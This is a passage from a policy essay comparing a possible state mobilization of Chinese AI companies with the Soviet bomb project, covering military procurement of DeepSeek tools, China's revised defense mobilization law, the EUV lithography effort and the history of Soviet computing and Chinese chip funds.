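CSET's data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published R1. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 in which the military sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number, since the procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, but it shows that the military wanted DeepSeek's models in particular.

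Private companies won most of these contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built around Huawei's chips and has clearance for secret work. Its military contracts were for AI hardware. The winners were companies that install and adapt DeepSeek's model for the army, and DeepSeek itself was not among those Cheung and Lau describe.

They also found that military researchers disagreed about DeepSeek. Some praised it for running on modest Chinese chips, which would suit drones and ships with little power or bandwidth. Others wrote that R1 was too large for small vehicles and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Several worried that enemies could study or tamper with an open model. Police are testing DeepSeek for surveillance, but officers mostly use it to draft documents.

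Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a similar interest in projects that included robot dogs and swarms of drones that recognize targets, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner*. Several tenders named DeepSeek, and only one named Qwen, Alibaba's model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in a paper that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a human team. Their claim does not show that any military unit uses the system.

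The Cairo Review essay of 2026 argues that Chinese laboratories are not deeply involved in military work. Whether this conflicts with these findings depends on what counts as involvement. An AI company that sells the army a service, as iFlytek Digital did with its translation system, knows its customer and can, at least in principle, decline the next order. If another firm builds a military tool around a model that a laboratory has published, the laboratory may not know and has no practical way to refuse. When a laboratory develops a system to the army's specifications, the army directs its research.

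Most of the public evidence about DeepSeek concerns tools that other firms build from its open models. Chinese universities and state institutes carry out research commissioned by the military. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won a contract worth about $167,000 to develop an "intelligent decision control system". Neither Cheung and Lau's study nor The Decoder's summary of Reuters describes such a contract with DeepSeek or Alibaba. The US State Department has said that DeepSeek supports China's military and intelligence operations, but the tenders alone do not prove it. The Cairo Review's claim therefore fits the public record on who directs the leading laboratories, though classified contracts could show otherwise. It would be wrong to conclude that the army does not benefit from their work.

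Open publication of model weights makes the difference less important to the army. In the United States, the Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic over what it could do with Claude, because Anthropic kept the weights and set the terms of use. The Chinese army can take a copy of R1 and hire a contractor to work on it without involving DeepSeek. This gives the army a finished model, but it would need a contract, an order or a willing founder to decide what DeepSeek builds next.

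### The Pentagon's list

On June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list. Tencent had been on it since 2025. The Pentagon had posted a similar version in February and withdrawn it within minutes. White House officials objected that it dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, according to *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The June version restored both.

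A listing has few immediate legal effects. The Pentagon increasingly uses it to keep companies out of military contracts and research funding, and investors regard it as a warning that harsher restrictions may follow. The companies did not immediately comment to Bloomberg in June, although many on the list had earlier denied supporting the Chinese military. John McEntee, a former Trump official who lobbies for Tencent, said that by the same logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies. General Motors does have a subsidiary that sells vehicles to the US Army, which weakens his comparison.

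McEntee has a better point about how broad the criteria are. The Pentagon described what the companies did in general terms, as "providing commercial services, manufacturing, producing, or exporting". O'Keeffe notes that the Pentagon could in theory use military-civil fusion to justify listing almost any Chinese company with business in the United States. A company could be listed for selling office software to the army or for designing a weapon. In Alibaba's case, the one tender that Reuters found naming Qwen shows that a military buyer wanted the model, but not that Alibaba built anything at the army's request.

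## What would a Soviet-style mobilization of Chinese AI companies look like?

The Chinese state can already block an AI product, refuse an engineer permission to travel or buy a stake in a laboratory, but nobody in Beijing commands the whole field as Beria commanded the bomb project. A Soviet-style mobilization would put one body in charge of every company, ministry and institute needed for the work. It would also exempt that body from the budget rules and reporting duties that normally slow officials.

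### The Soviet organization and its Chinese counterparts

| Function | Soviet bomb project | Nearest counterpart for Chinese AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top political body | Special Committee under Beria, answering to Stalin | Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body under Ding Xuexiang | A single task, since the commission covers all of science and technology |
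| Executive agency | First Main Directorate under Vannikov | None | An agency with its own laboratories, data centers and budget |
| Scientific lead | Kurchatov | None, though heads of state-backed institutes brief the leadership | A scientist whose technical choices bind every laboratory |
| Transfer of plants | Decrees that moved mines, factories and institutes within days | Requisition under the mobilization law | A precedent involving an AI company |
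| Priority supply | "Special expenditures" in the national plan | State companies that build computing capacity | A rule that puts one AI project first for chips and power |
| Secrecy | Highest classification, closed settlements, code words | Travel approval for key staff | Secret research sites, since leading laboratories publish their models |
| Labor | Prisoners, soldiers and staff transferred by order | High pay, and a wartime call-up under the mobilization law | Power to assign engineers to a laboratory in peacetime |

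Ding Xuexiang is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) identifies him as the commission's director. His rank is roughly the same as Beria's in 1945, but he is responsible for everything from basic research to chips, while Beria had one product to deliver.

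China's lack of an executive agency for AI matters more. The Soviet First Main Directorate ran its own mines, factories and institutes, so its head, Vannikov, could carry out much of an order without asking another minister. None of the Chinese agencies that regulate AI companies trains models, and none can tell the others what to do.

Beijing consults AI scientists, but it has not given any of them Kurchatov's position either. Zhou Bowen and Song-Chun Zhu both have state backing, yet neither can tell DeepSeek which model to train. Zhou Bowen heads the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and briefed Premier Li Qiang and other ministers on AI in February 2026, according to the government website gov.cn. Song-Chun Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020 with money and support from the city and the science ministry.

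At the February session, Li asked officials to better coordinate data, computing power and electricity, which is the closest the government has come to Gosplan's special heading. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that the head of the agency that supervises China's largest state companies told them that month to act as key providers of AI computing. This could shift custody of model weights to the state without any mobilization. If a private laboratory trained its models on a state telephone company's machines, that company would physically hold the weights.

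### What the mobilization law allows

China's nearest equivalent to Stalin's decree of August 1945 is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. The legislature first revised it on August 28, 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) quotes the mobilization procedure in China's National Defense Mobilization Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose a general or partial mobilization. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on it, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the commission can take mobilization measures before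 that decision, while reporting to the legislature. A National Defense Mobilization Committee coordinates the work under Party leadership.

These steps would hardly delay a determined leadership. Xi Jinping is president, chairs the military commission and leads the Party, and the legislature's Standing Committee does not defy him. The committee passed the original mobilization law with one vote against and one abstention, according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*.

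The revision also widened the grounds for mobilizing. To the 2010 law's list of threats to sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity and security, it added threats to "development interests". That phrase was already in the National Defense Law as revised in 2020, according to the Nepali news site Onlinekhabar. Read broadly, it could cover American limits on chip sales, which would let Beijing mobilize its AI companies without a war. Beijing has not publicly adopted that reading.

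Once the leadership decides to mobilize, officials can requisition civilian facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). Only personal necessities and the property of care institutions are exempt. Requisition is temporary, but the same chapter of the law also covers expropriation, which transfers ownership to the state. The revision added data and software to the items the state must hold in reserve for an emergency, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, and model weights are arguably both data and software.

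The law also lets the state call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense duties, with exemptions for groups such as primary school teachers, according to *China își pune economia pe picior de război*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. People or companies that refuse face fines, compulsion, detention and in some cases prosecution.

For a government that wanted its own AI project, however, the law has several limits. In peacetime, companies must prepare and answer surveys of what they could contribute, but they don't have to carry out assigned tasks until there is a mobilization decision. Officials could use a survey to find out where the chips are, but not to take them.

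Hoffman argues in her commentary *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that Chinese AI developers are already subject to mobilization planning and that even Moonshot's Kimi K3 model is an asset the state can mobilize. She is right that their duties begin in peacetime, but they have no duty to hand anything over in peacetime.

The law's general provisions do not mention AI. Article 8 promotes "advanced technologies" and mobilization forces in "emerging fields", and officials very probably had AI in mind. But Datenna, which sells intelligence about Chinese companies and benefits when its clients worry, is wrong to claim that the article explicitly brings AI into the law. Datenna also claims that Article 7 removes any legal barrier between company data and the army, but the article requires the state to set up a data system and collect data according to law.

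Mobilization is also temporary, because officials must lift the measures by the same procedure once the threat has passed. The cabinet and military commission could keep them in place for years by insisting that the threat remained, but a company would still have a claim to its property. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, provides for fair compensation for direct losses. A cloud company could presumably claim for damaged machines, but perhaps not for customers lost to a competitor.

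Even a full mobilization would not give China an equivalent of the First Main Directorate, the agency that ran the Soviet bomb project. The law lets officials requisition data centers and order factories to produce, but to run a multi-year research program they would still need an organization, a budget and someone to choose the experiments.

### The new whole-of-nation system

Chinese leaders can also concentrate resources without an emergency or a vote, through what they call the new whole-of-nation system. The word "new" distinguishes it from the planned economy. The older model is "two bombs, one satellite", the state program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite under Mao. China therefore has its own precedent for a command project and would not need to copy the Soviet one.

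Xi urged officials in January 2026 to use a "whole-of-nation" approach to break bottlenecks in Chinese technology, Tom's Hardware reported. In July, Ding asked the country's two scientific academies to use the same approach to make China more self-reliant, according to gov.cn.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), a Jamestown Foundation paper, describes how China divides AI work between the state and companies. The state builds computing centers, pays for research programs and competitions, and sets standards for models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products at scale. The state directs this work, but the companies keep their owners and customers and still compete with one another.

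### The extreme-ultraviolet lithography project

The whole-of-nation system comes closest to the Soviet project in chipmaking. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block such sales.

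Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, partly with components from older equipment bought secondhand. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make chips on it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

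The project resembles the Soviet one in more than its nickname, which came from Reuters' sources, not the government. The work falls under a semiconductor strategy that Ding runs, according to state media. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and one newcomer recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with help to buy a home, much as Stalin offered Kurchatov cars and country houses. Both projects began by copying a foreign design.

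Other institutions each had an assigned task, as in the resolutions for Design Bureau No. 11. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, an optics institute in Changchun for the optical system and a Shanghai equipment maker for assembling the machine. Two teams were developing light sources in parallel, much as Kurchatov pursued several enrichment methods at once.

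The main difference is the role of Huawei, the electronics company. Reuters' sources said the government runs the project, while Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. They said its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders. Huawei does part of Vannikov's job without his legal powers. It also sells phones and AI chips, so it would profit from success in a way no Soviet ministry could. Its employees are under tighter control than most. Those on chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week, and colleagues on other teams do not know what they are working on.

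Nearly all of this account rests on anonymous sources. Two people with knowledge of the project supplied most of it, and others confirmed parts. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters. Global Times, a Party newspaper, attacked Reuters in a commentary for relying on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed, according to Asia Times.

Some confirmation came in October 2026, when Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment. iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian report of the meeting, notes that he gave no date. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), a German report, also treats the remark as confirmation. Yu's statement establishes that China is trying to build EUV equipment, but the evidence for the Shenzhen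 laboratory, its prototype and Huawei's role still comes from the Reuters account.

China made slow progress on chipmaking machines in 2026. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun to produce its own older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the EUV prototype had still made no chips by August. Chinese toolmakers were aiming to make about five of the older machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

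Besides the secret project, a start-up called Landau Flint is also developing an EUV light source. It showed a prototype at a Shanghai trade fair in the autumn, and its staff estimated that series production was three to five years away, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company lists its smaller model at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Landau Flint was founded in 2024 and has raised money from several investors, including an arm of the chipmaker SMIC. Soviet engineers could not have started a company to compete with the state's bomb project or shown their uranium filters in public.

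ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the machine works and roughly how, as the Soviet designers did with the bomb, but a frontier AI project would have no finished machine to copy.

### One order, three forms of mobilization

Beijing could organize AI companies in at least three ways: put them under a ministry, form a consortium led by one company, or steer separate firms toward the same goal. A hypothetical order from Beijing illustrates how each would affect control.

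Suppose the leadership wants, within a year, a model that finds flaws in the software of power grids and military networks. It orders a large cloud company to set aside 50,000 AI chips, and a private laboratory to supply its best unreleased model and 150 researchers and to publish nothing from the work. The order and its numbers are illustrative.

#### Takeover under a ministry

The cabinet sets up a new directorate inside the industry ministry, and the order requires both companies to transfer assets to it. The cloud group hands over two data centers with their staff. The laboratory becomes a state institute, and its founder stays as chief scientist, much as Khariton became chief designer at Sarov. A deputy minister runs the institute and reports to Ding's commission every month.

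Outside an emergency, the mobilization law would not authorize the transfer, so the government would need a new law or a sale the owners could not refuse. It would also have to deal with investors. If a laboratory had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, the government could take the Chinese business and leave foreign shareholders with a shell company.

#### A consortium led by one company

The commission gives the goal to a lead company and tells the others to cooperate, as in the lithography project. The cloud group keeps its data centers but lets the lead company schedule work on the 50,000 chips. The laboratory lends its researchers and copies its model to a guarded site that the lead company runs. The laboratory keeps its own copy and continues to sell its older models.

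The lead company would gain the most. If it sold its own cloud services or models, it would learn its competitors' methods under state protection. The laboratory's founder might send his second-best people, and the lead company might suspect that he had. In 1942 DuPont could insist on complete control of the plutonium plants partly because its partners were universities rather than competitors.

#### Steering separate firms

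Officials split the order into separate offers from different state bodies. The planning agency offers the cloud group cheap electricity and loans if it reserves chips for security research. A state grid company invites bids for a tool that finds software flaws. The internet regulator suggests to the laboratory that its next public model will pass registration more easily if a government team can test the unreleased one first. The laboratory may decide the contract is worth taking, and two of its competitors may also bid.

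Here the companies keep the right to refuse, but they cannot know beforehand what the consequences will be. Officials may not learn how good a laboratory's best model is, and nobody guarantees that the work will finish within a year.

| Part of control | Takeover | Consortium | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns the laboratory and the two data centers | Companies keep their assets, and the contract settles who owns the new model | Each company owns its model, unless the contract transfers it |
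| Custody | The directorate | The lead company, with a copy of the old model at the laboratory | Each company, though officials may get access for tests |
| Direction | The directorate | The commission sets the goal, and the lead company sets the daily work | Each company, within terms set by the buyer and regulators |
| Authority to stop | The top leadership | The commission, and in practice the lead company | The company can end its own project, and regulators can block a public release |

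Regulators can already block a public release, so mobilization would mainly give the state control over work inside the laboratory. The consortium would provide most of that control without the state having to buy anyone out, which may be why Beijing chose something similar for lithography.

### Is Beijing moving this way?

Johnson makes the strongest case that Beijing wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and not just useful software. He traces this goal through official documents and statements. A 2017 national plan listed "general" AI models as a research target. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a key to global technological competition, and returned to the subject in April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Beijing's city government adopted measures in 2023 calling for new paths toward general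 AI, and Anhui province had a three-year plan for it. In August 2025 the cabinet's "AI+" program set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Much depends on the translation of the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI in the American sense or simply "general-purpose AI", as opposed to software for one task such as recognizing faces. Some items on Johnson's list, such as the instruction to put large models into factories, fit the second meaning at least as well. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term.

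ChinaTalk presented this dispute in early 2025 as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer pointed out that the Politburo had called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023, just after ChatGPT became famous. The Skeptic replied that the Party's main newspaper had explained the term a few months later as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry's projects under the same heading aimed for data centers with only 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

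They also disagreed about funding. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and the Believer took every major ministry's attendance at the launch as proof of commitment. The Skeptic noted that the money would also go to robots, drones and new materials, and that state banks are reluctant to fund risky research. By the Skeptic's estimate, China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across many small, often underused clusters.

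ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case and found no sign of a whole-of-nation effort to centralize resources for AGI. The Skeptic's claim about investors is now out of date. In early 2025 no major Chinese start-up other than DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion, but DeepSeek's reported valuation has since passed 600 billion yuan. DeepSeek's founder kept control of the company, so the investment is evidence of investors' enthusiasm rather than of a command project.

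Johnson and ChinaTalk disagree more about Beijing's ambitions for AI than about how its development is organized. Johnson writes that Beijing is not pursuing a "quixotic moonshot" and that it wants research and everyday use to advance together. Neither describes anything like a First Main Directorate for AI. A government can consider a technology vital and still decide that competing companies will develop it better than a ministry would.

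The Cairo Review essay describes Beijing's approach as "steering before seizure". It argues that the party-state has so many ways to influence companies that it rarely needs to own them. Official policy still supports a private sector alongside the state one, and a 2025 law on the private economy confirmed this. The government can build computing centers, buy services, set standards and bring companies into national projects while leaving their owners in place. According to the essay, China is probably further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to steering companies in practice.

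It lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

1. A laboratory becomes indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military or security work.
2. A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat, social unrest or a flow of political information that regulators cannot contain.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to chips.
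4. The United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
5. The state loses control of computing power because laboratories rely on foreign data centers, foreign cloud services or foreign owners.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, require government access and control who gets chips before it expropriated any company. Beijing has already responded to a mild version of the fifth condition by restricting American investment in AI start-ups, without taking over any company. That supports the essay's prediction, though one mild case cannot show what Beijing would do in a war.

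The Cairo Review suggests that the fourth condition may be the most important, and events in the United States are a reason to watch it. Reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If Chinese officials believed that no Chinese laboratory could match Mythos, they would have a reason to pool chips and researchers, much as Stalin pooled Soviet resources after Hiroshima. Unlike Stalin, they could start with several companies that already know how to build advanced models.

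So far Ding's public statements point away from a sealed project. In April 2026 he called for self-reliance in AI and open international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). Speeches are weak evidence, since the lithography work went on in secret while officials praised openness. The open models that Chinese laboratories keep publishing with official permission are stronger evidence, because a government preparing a Soviet-style project would want to keep its best models within the country.

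## Would state command speed up frontier AI or slow it down?

The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Stalin's decree, and people who want governments to take charge of AI often cite that speed. Whether state command would also speed up AI depends on what holds the companies back. If they mainly lack chips and electricity, a state could probably help by pooling them, but state command might slow the companies down if they mainly need to find out what works.

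### What a pooled project could train

Rival companies each train much the same model on their own share of the chips. A state project could put all those chips into a single training run. It could also make suppliers fill its orders first, as Groves did with steel, and keep paying if the first attempt failed.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US project of this kind could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many as the largest model had used when they wrote, and 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. They assumed that the government would combine the companies' chips and spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo moon program at its peak.

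Berg and Ho calculated the size of the project's training run in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. A 100-day run, with the chips reaching 40 percent of their theoretical speed, then comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second uses a projection of Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

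The whole effort would put training about two years ahead of the existing trend, in which the largest runs grew fourfold each year. Pooling computing power would alone account for about one of those years, because the project would have four to five times as much as the largest company.

Later figures support the estimate for pooling. In December 2025 the five largest American laboratories together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, the biggest of them. At fourfold growth a year, pooling that power would give a lead of slightly less than a year. A government could take more computing power than that, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But much of the rest serves other businesses, which pay for the chips.

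The need for funding has become a weaker reason for state command. Four American companies plan to spend about three times as much on capital projects in 2026 as Berg and Ho's project would have spent in a year, though not all of it is for AI.

Electricity could be a bigger problem than Berg and Ho expected. They calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and noted that power companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. But they reduced their power estimate because they assumed the chips would work at 40 percent of their speed. At full power, the chips would need about 18 gigawatts.

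Governments can shorten construction only so far. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, but Meta's Hyperion, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Berg and Ho add that developers must work up to much larger models through trial runs, which take time however many chips they have. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply.

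China would gain much less from pooling its companies' chips. Excluding smuggled and rented chips, those companies had roughly a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a state project that took every chip would have had less computing power than OpenAI alone was using.

### What the bomb builders had that AI developers lack

Stalin's bomb project had a simple goal, and one test explosion could show whether it had been met. Spies had supplied a design that worked, the state was the only customer, and even a few bombs were useful. AI developers have no such end point. They learn which methods work by training models, and they learn what the models are good for partly from their users. Their best staff can leave for a competitor, and rivals may overtake them before a training run finishes.

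Uncertainty alone did not make state command fail, however. Groves and Kurchatov both allowed for uncertainty by pursuing several ways of producing bomb material at once, while Kapitsa wanted a single line of work. People who favor a national AI project because it would avoid duplicated training runs are arguing for Kapitsa's approach, which neither bomb project followed.

A state can make it harder for staff to leave. According to a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. Such an order can keep a team together, but it also closes one way that methods spread between laboratories.

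People cite the bomb projects as precedents for command because they succeeded, so the sample is also biased. Soviet computing is a useful check because it had the same owner and planners as the Soviet bomb project and, from the late 1960s, a large budget.

### How the Soviet Union came to copy IBM

Soviet computing began well but was far behind by the mid-1960s. In 1951 Soviet engineers completed the first stored-program computer in continental Europe, two years after the first British one, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20, an important model, and its successor in about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers if it had pressed for them. In those years, the low priority given to computing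 probably harmed it more than state command did.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew a small machine could move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which they called Ryad, or "series".

Soviet officials decided in stages to copy IBM. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended reproducing a foreign design exactly, so that Soviet users could run foreign software. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project that year, describes this in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. On December 30 the Party leadership and the Council of Ministers passed a plan for mass production, Resolution No. 1180/420, which also allowed the purchase of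 Western technology.

Some officials still preferred British or West German designs, and the government settled on the System/360 only at the end of 1969. Levin writes that the System/360 was the more practical choice because the government had not provided the foreign currency to license the European machines, while translated IBM manuals were on sale in Soviet bookshops. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to follow IBM's design at least five years before the decision.

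### What followed

The Soviet Union gave the project a large share of its resources and brought in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. Dorodnitsyn had estimated the cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion, while IBM's program cost an estimated $5 billion. Soviet sources cited in the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) put the number of people involved at 300,000, compared with 172,000 in the entire American computer industry.

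Even so, the project was at least three years late by 1973. Soviet planners had apparently counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but CIA analysts expected a few hundred. Soviet factories were not mass-producing integrated circuits when the project began, so the planners had to develop the components and the computers at the same time. One mid-sized model cost about 900,000 rubles, roughly five times the price of its IBM equivalent at the official exchange rate.

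The engineers eventually produced working computers. By 1979 several thousand were in use, and Goodman thought one could reasonably argue that the Soviet bloc had the second-largest computer company in the world. But the engineers had taken as long to copy the System/360 as IBM had to develop it. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, which the Soviet bloc began copying.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc's users in the late 1980s to have machines like Western models of the early 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at anywhere from at least three years in memory chips to more than ten in high-performance disk storage. Another declassified CIA report says that after two decades of effort, fewer than 10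 percent of Soviet enterprises had computerized management systems.

Soviet records also show the lag, which an intelligence agency could have misjudged. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that the Soviet leadership acknowledged in 1967 that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap was growing.

### Why Soviet computing fell behind

Historians and participants disagree about how much harm the copying did. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) treats the 1967 resolution as a turning point because it drew money away from Soviet research and made progress depend on foreign firms. Several researchers left the field. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had opposed the decision, resigned in 1970 and later said "we chose the wrong one" of the two possible paths. Bodrova and Kalinov blame officials who put their own departments first, underrated the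 industry and ignored the alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

Levin defends the choice, though in doing so he is defending his own work. He writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write the operating systems and other basic software for the new machines, and that the European companies whose designs some officials preferred later fell behind IBM too. The lag was already wide before anyone adopted IBM's design, so copying cannot be its only cause.

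According to Goodman, both before and after the decision, planners assigned each factory its customers and judged it mainly by how many central processors it made. Managers therefore had little reason to make reliable printers or help users whose machines had failed. American manufacturers had to keep their customers, and many of their technical advances began with something a customer wanted. CIA analysts gave similar reasons in 1985, including secrecy, production quotas, weak rewards for taking risks and poor feedback from users.

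The Soviet state had also copied an American design for the bomb, with better results. The design that Khariton's bureau began to copy in 1946 still worked in 1949, whereas the System/360 was out of date by the time Soviet factories could make it in quantity. Command also worked better for computing when the state needed only a few machines. CIA analysts believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, and that other users would bear the shortages.

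### China's bombs and its chip funds

China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" program achieved its goals. China tested an atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and a hydrogen bomb on June 17, 1967, and launched a satellite on April 24, 1970. It went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than three years, while the United States had taken more than seven. The leadership kept the program going after Moscow withdrew its specialists in 1960, and through the famine of those years. But other countries had already shown that all three were possible, and the state did not have to sell any of them.

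Computer chips are a harder test for a state, because factories have to make them by the billion at a price customers will pay, while foreign competitors keep improving theirs. China set up a national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, in 2014. Its three phases raised about 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. The fund buys shares in companies but leaves them to run their own plants, so the state has less control than it would under direct command.

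Some of the public money was wasted. In Wuhan, Hongxin planned a 128-billion-yuan factory with local government backing, but the project collapsed without producing a commercial chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group with liabilities of about 200 billion yuan, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and had to restructure under court supervision. In 2022 anti-corruption authorities began investigating several people who had managed the Big Fund.

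By official count, factories in China nevertheless made about 450 billion integrated circuits in 2024, more than four times as many as in 2014. Most were simple chips, and the total includes output from foreign-owned plants. In 2023 SMIC, a chipmaker that the fund had backed, supplied Huawei with a fairly advanced phone processor despite American export controls. Yet China fell well short of its goal of meeting 70 percent of its own chip demand by 2025. The state could finance factories, but it could not make them produce the best chips while foreign governments blocked sales of the best chipmaking machines.

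### Guo and Xu's argument, and the reply

In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the Stanford economists Guo and Xu (2026) argue that China's party-state can concentrate resources on an isolated breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, the first satellite, but that the Chinese system as a whole cannot keep innovating. They argue that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another, which requires secure property, independent courts, investors who take risks and customers with money to spend.

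Guo and Xu emphasize customers. American firms have a strong reason to automate because wages are high. China has weak demand, high unemployment and falling prices, which automation will not fix, and the state limits household income by directing capital to its own projects.

Fewer customers also mean less revenue and less information about how people use a model. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, while the leading Chinese models had between 10 million and 150 million monthly users each. DeepSeek loses more of this information by publishing its weights, since it learns little from people who run the model on their own machines. Guo and Xu describe the same problem in AI that Goodman described in Soviet computing.

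Guo and Xu's other evidence is less convincing. They put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15 percent, three times Epoch AI's count of what Chinese companies own. Even the higher share, though, would give a pooled Chinese project less than twice the computing power OpenAI was using. They also claim that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, but Britain industrialized when few of its people could vote. And they treat DeepSeek as a product of state mobilization, although it became famous while privately funded, before the state invested. DeepSeek is better evidence that risk-taking private investors can succeed in China, which they doubt.

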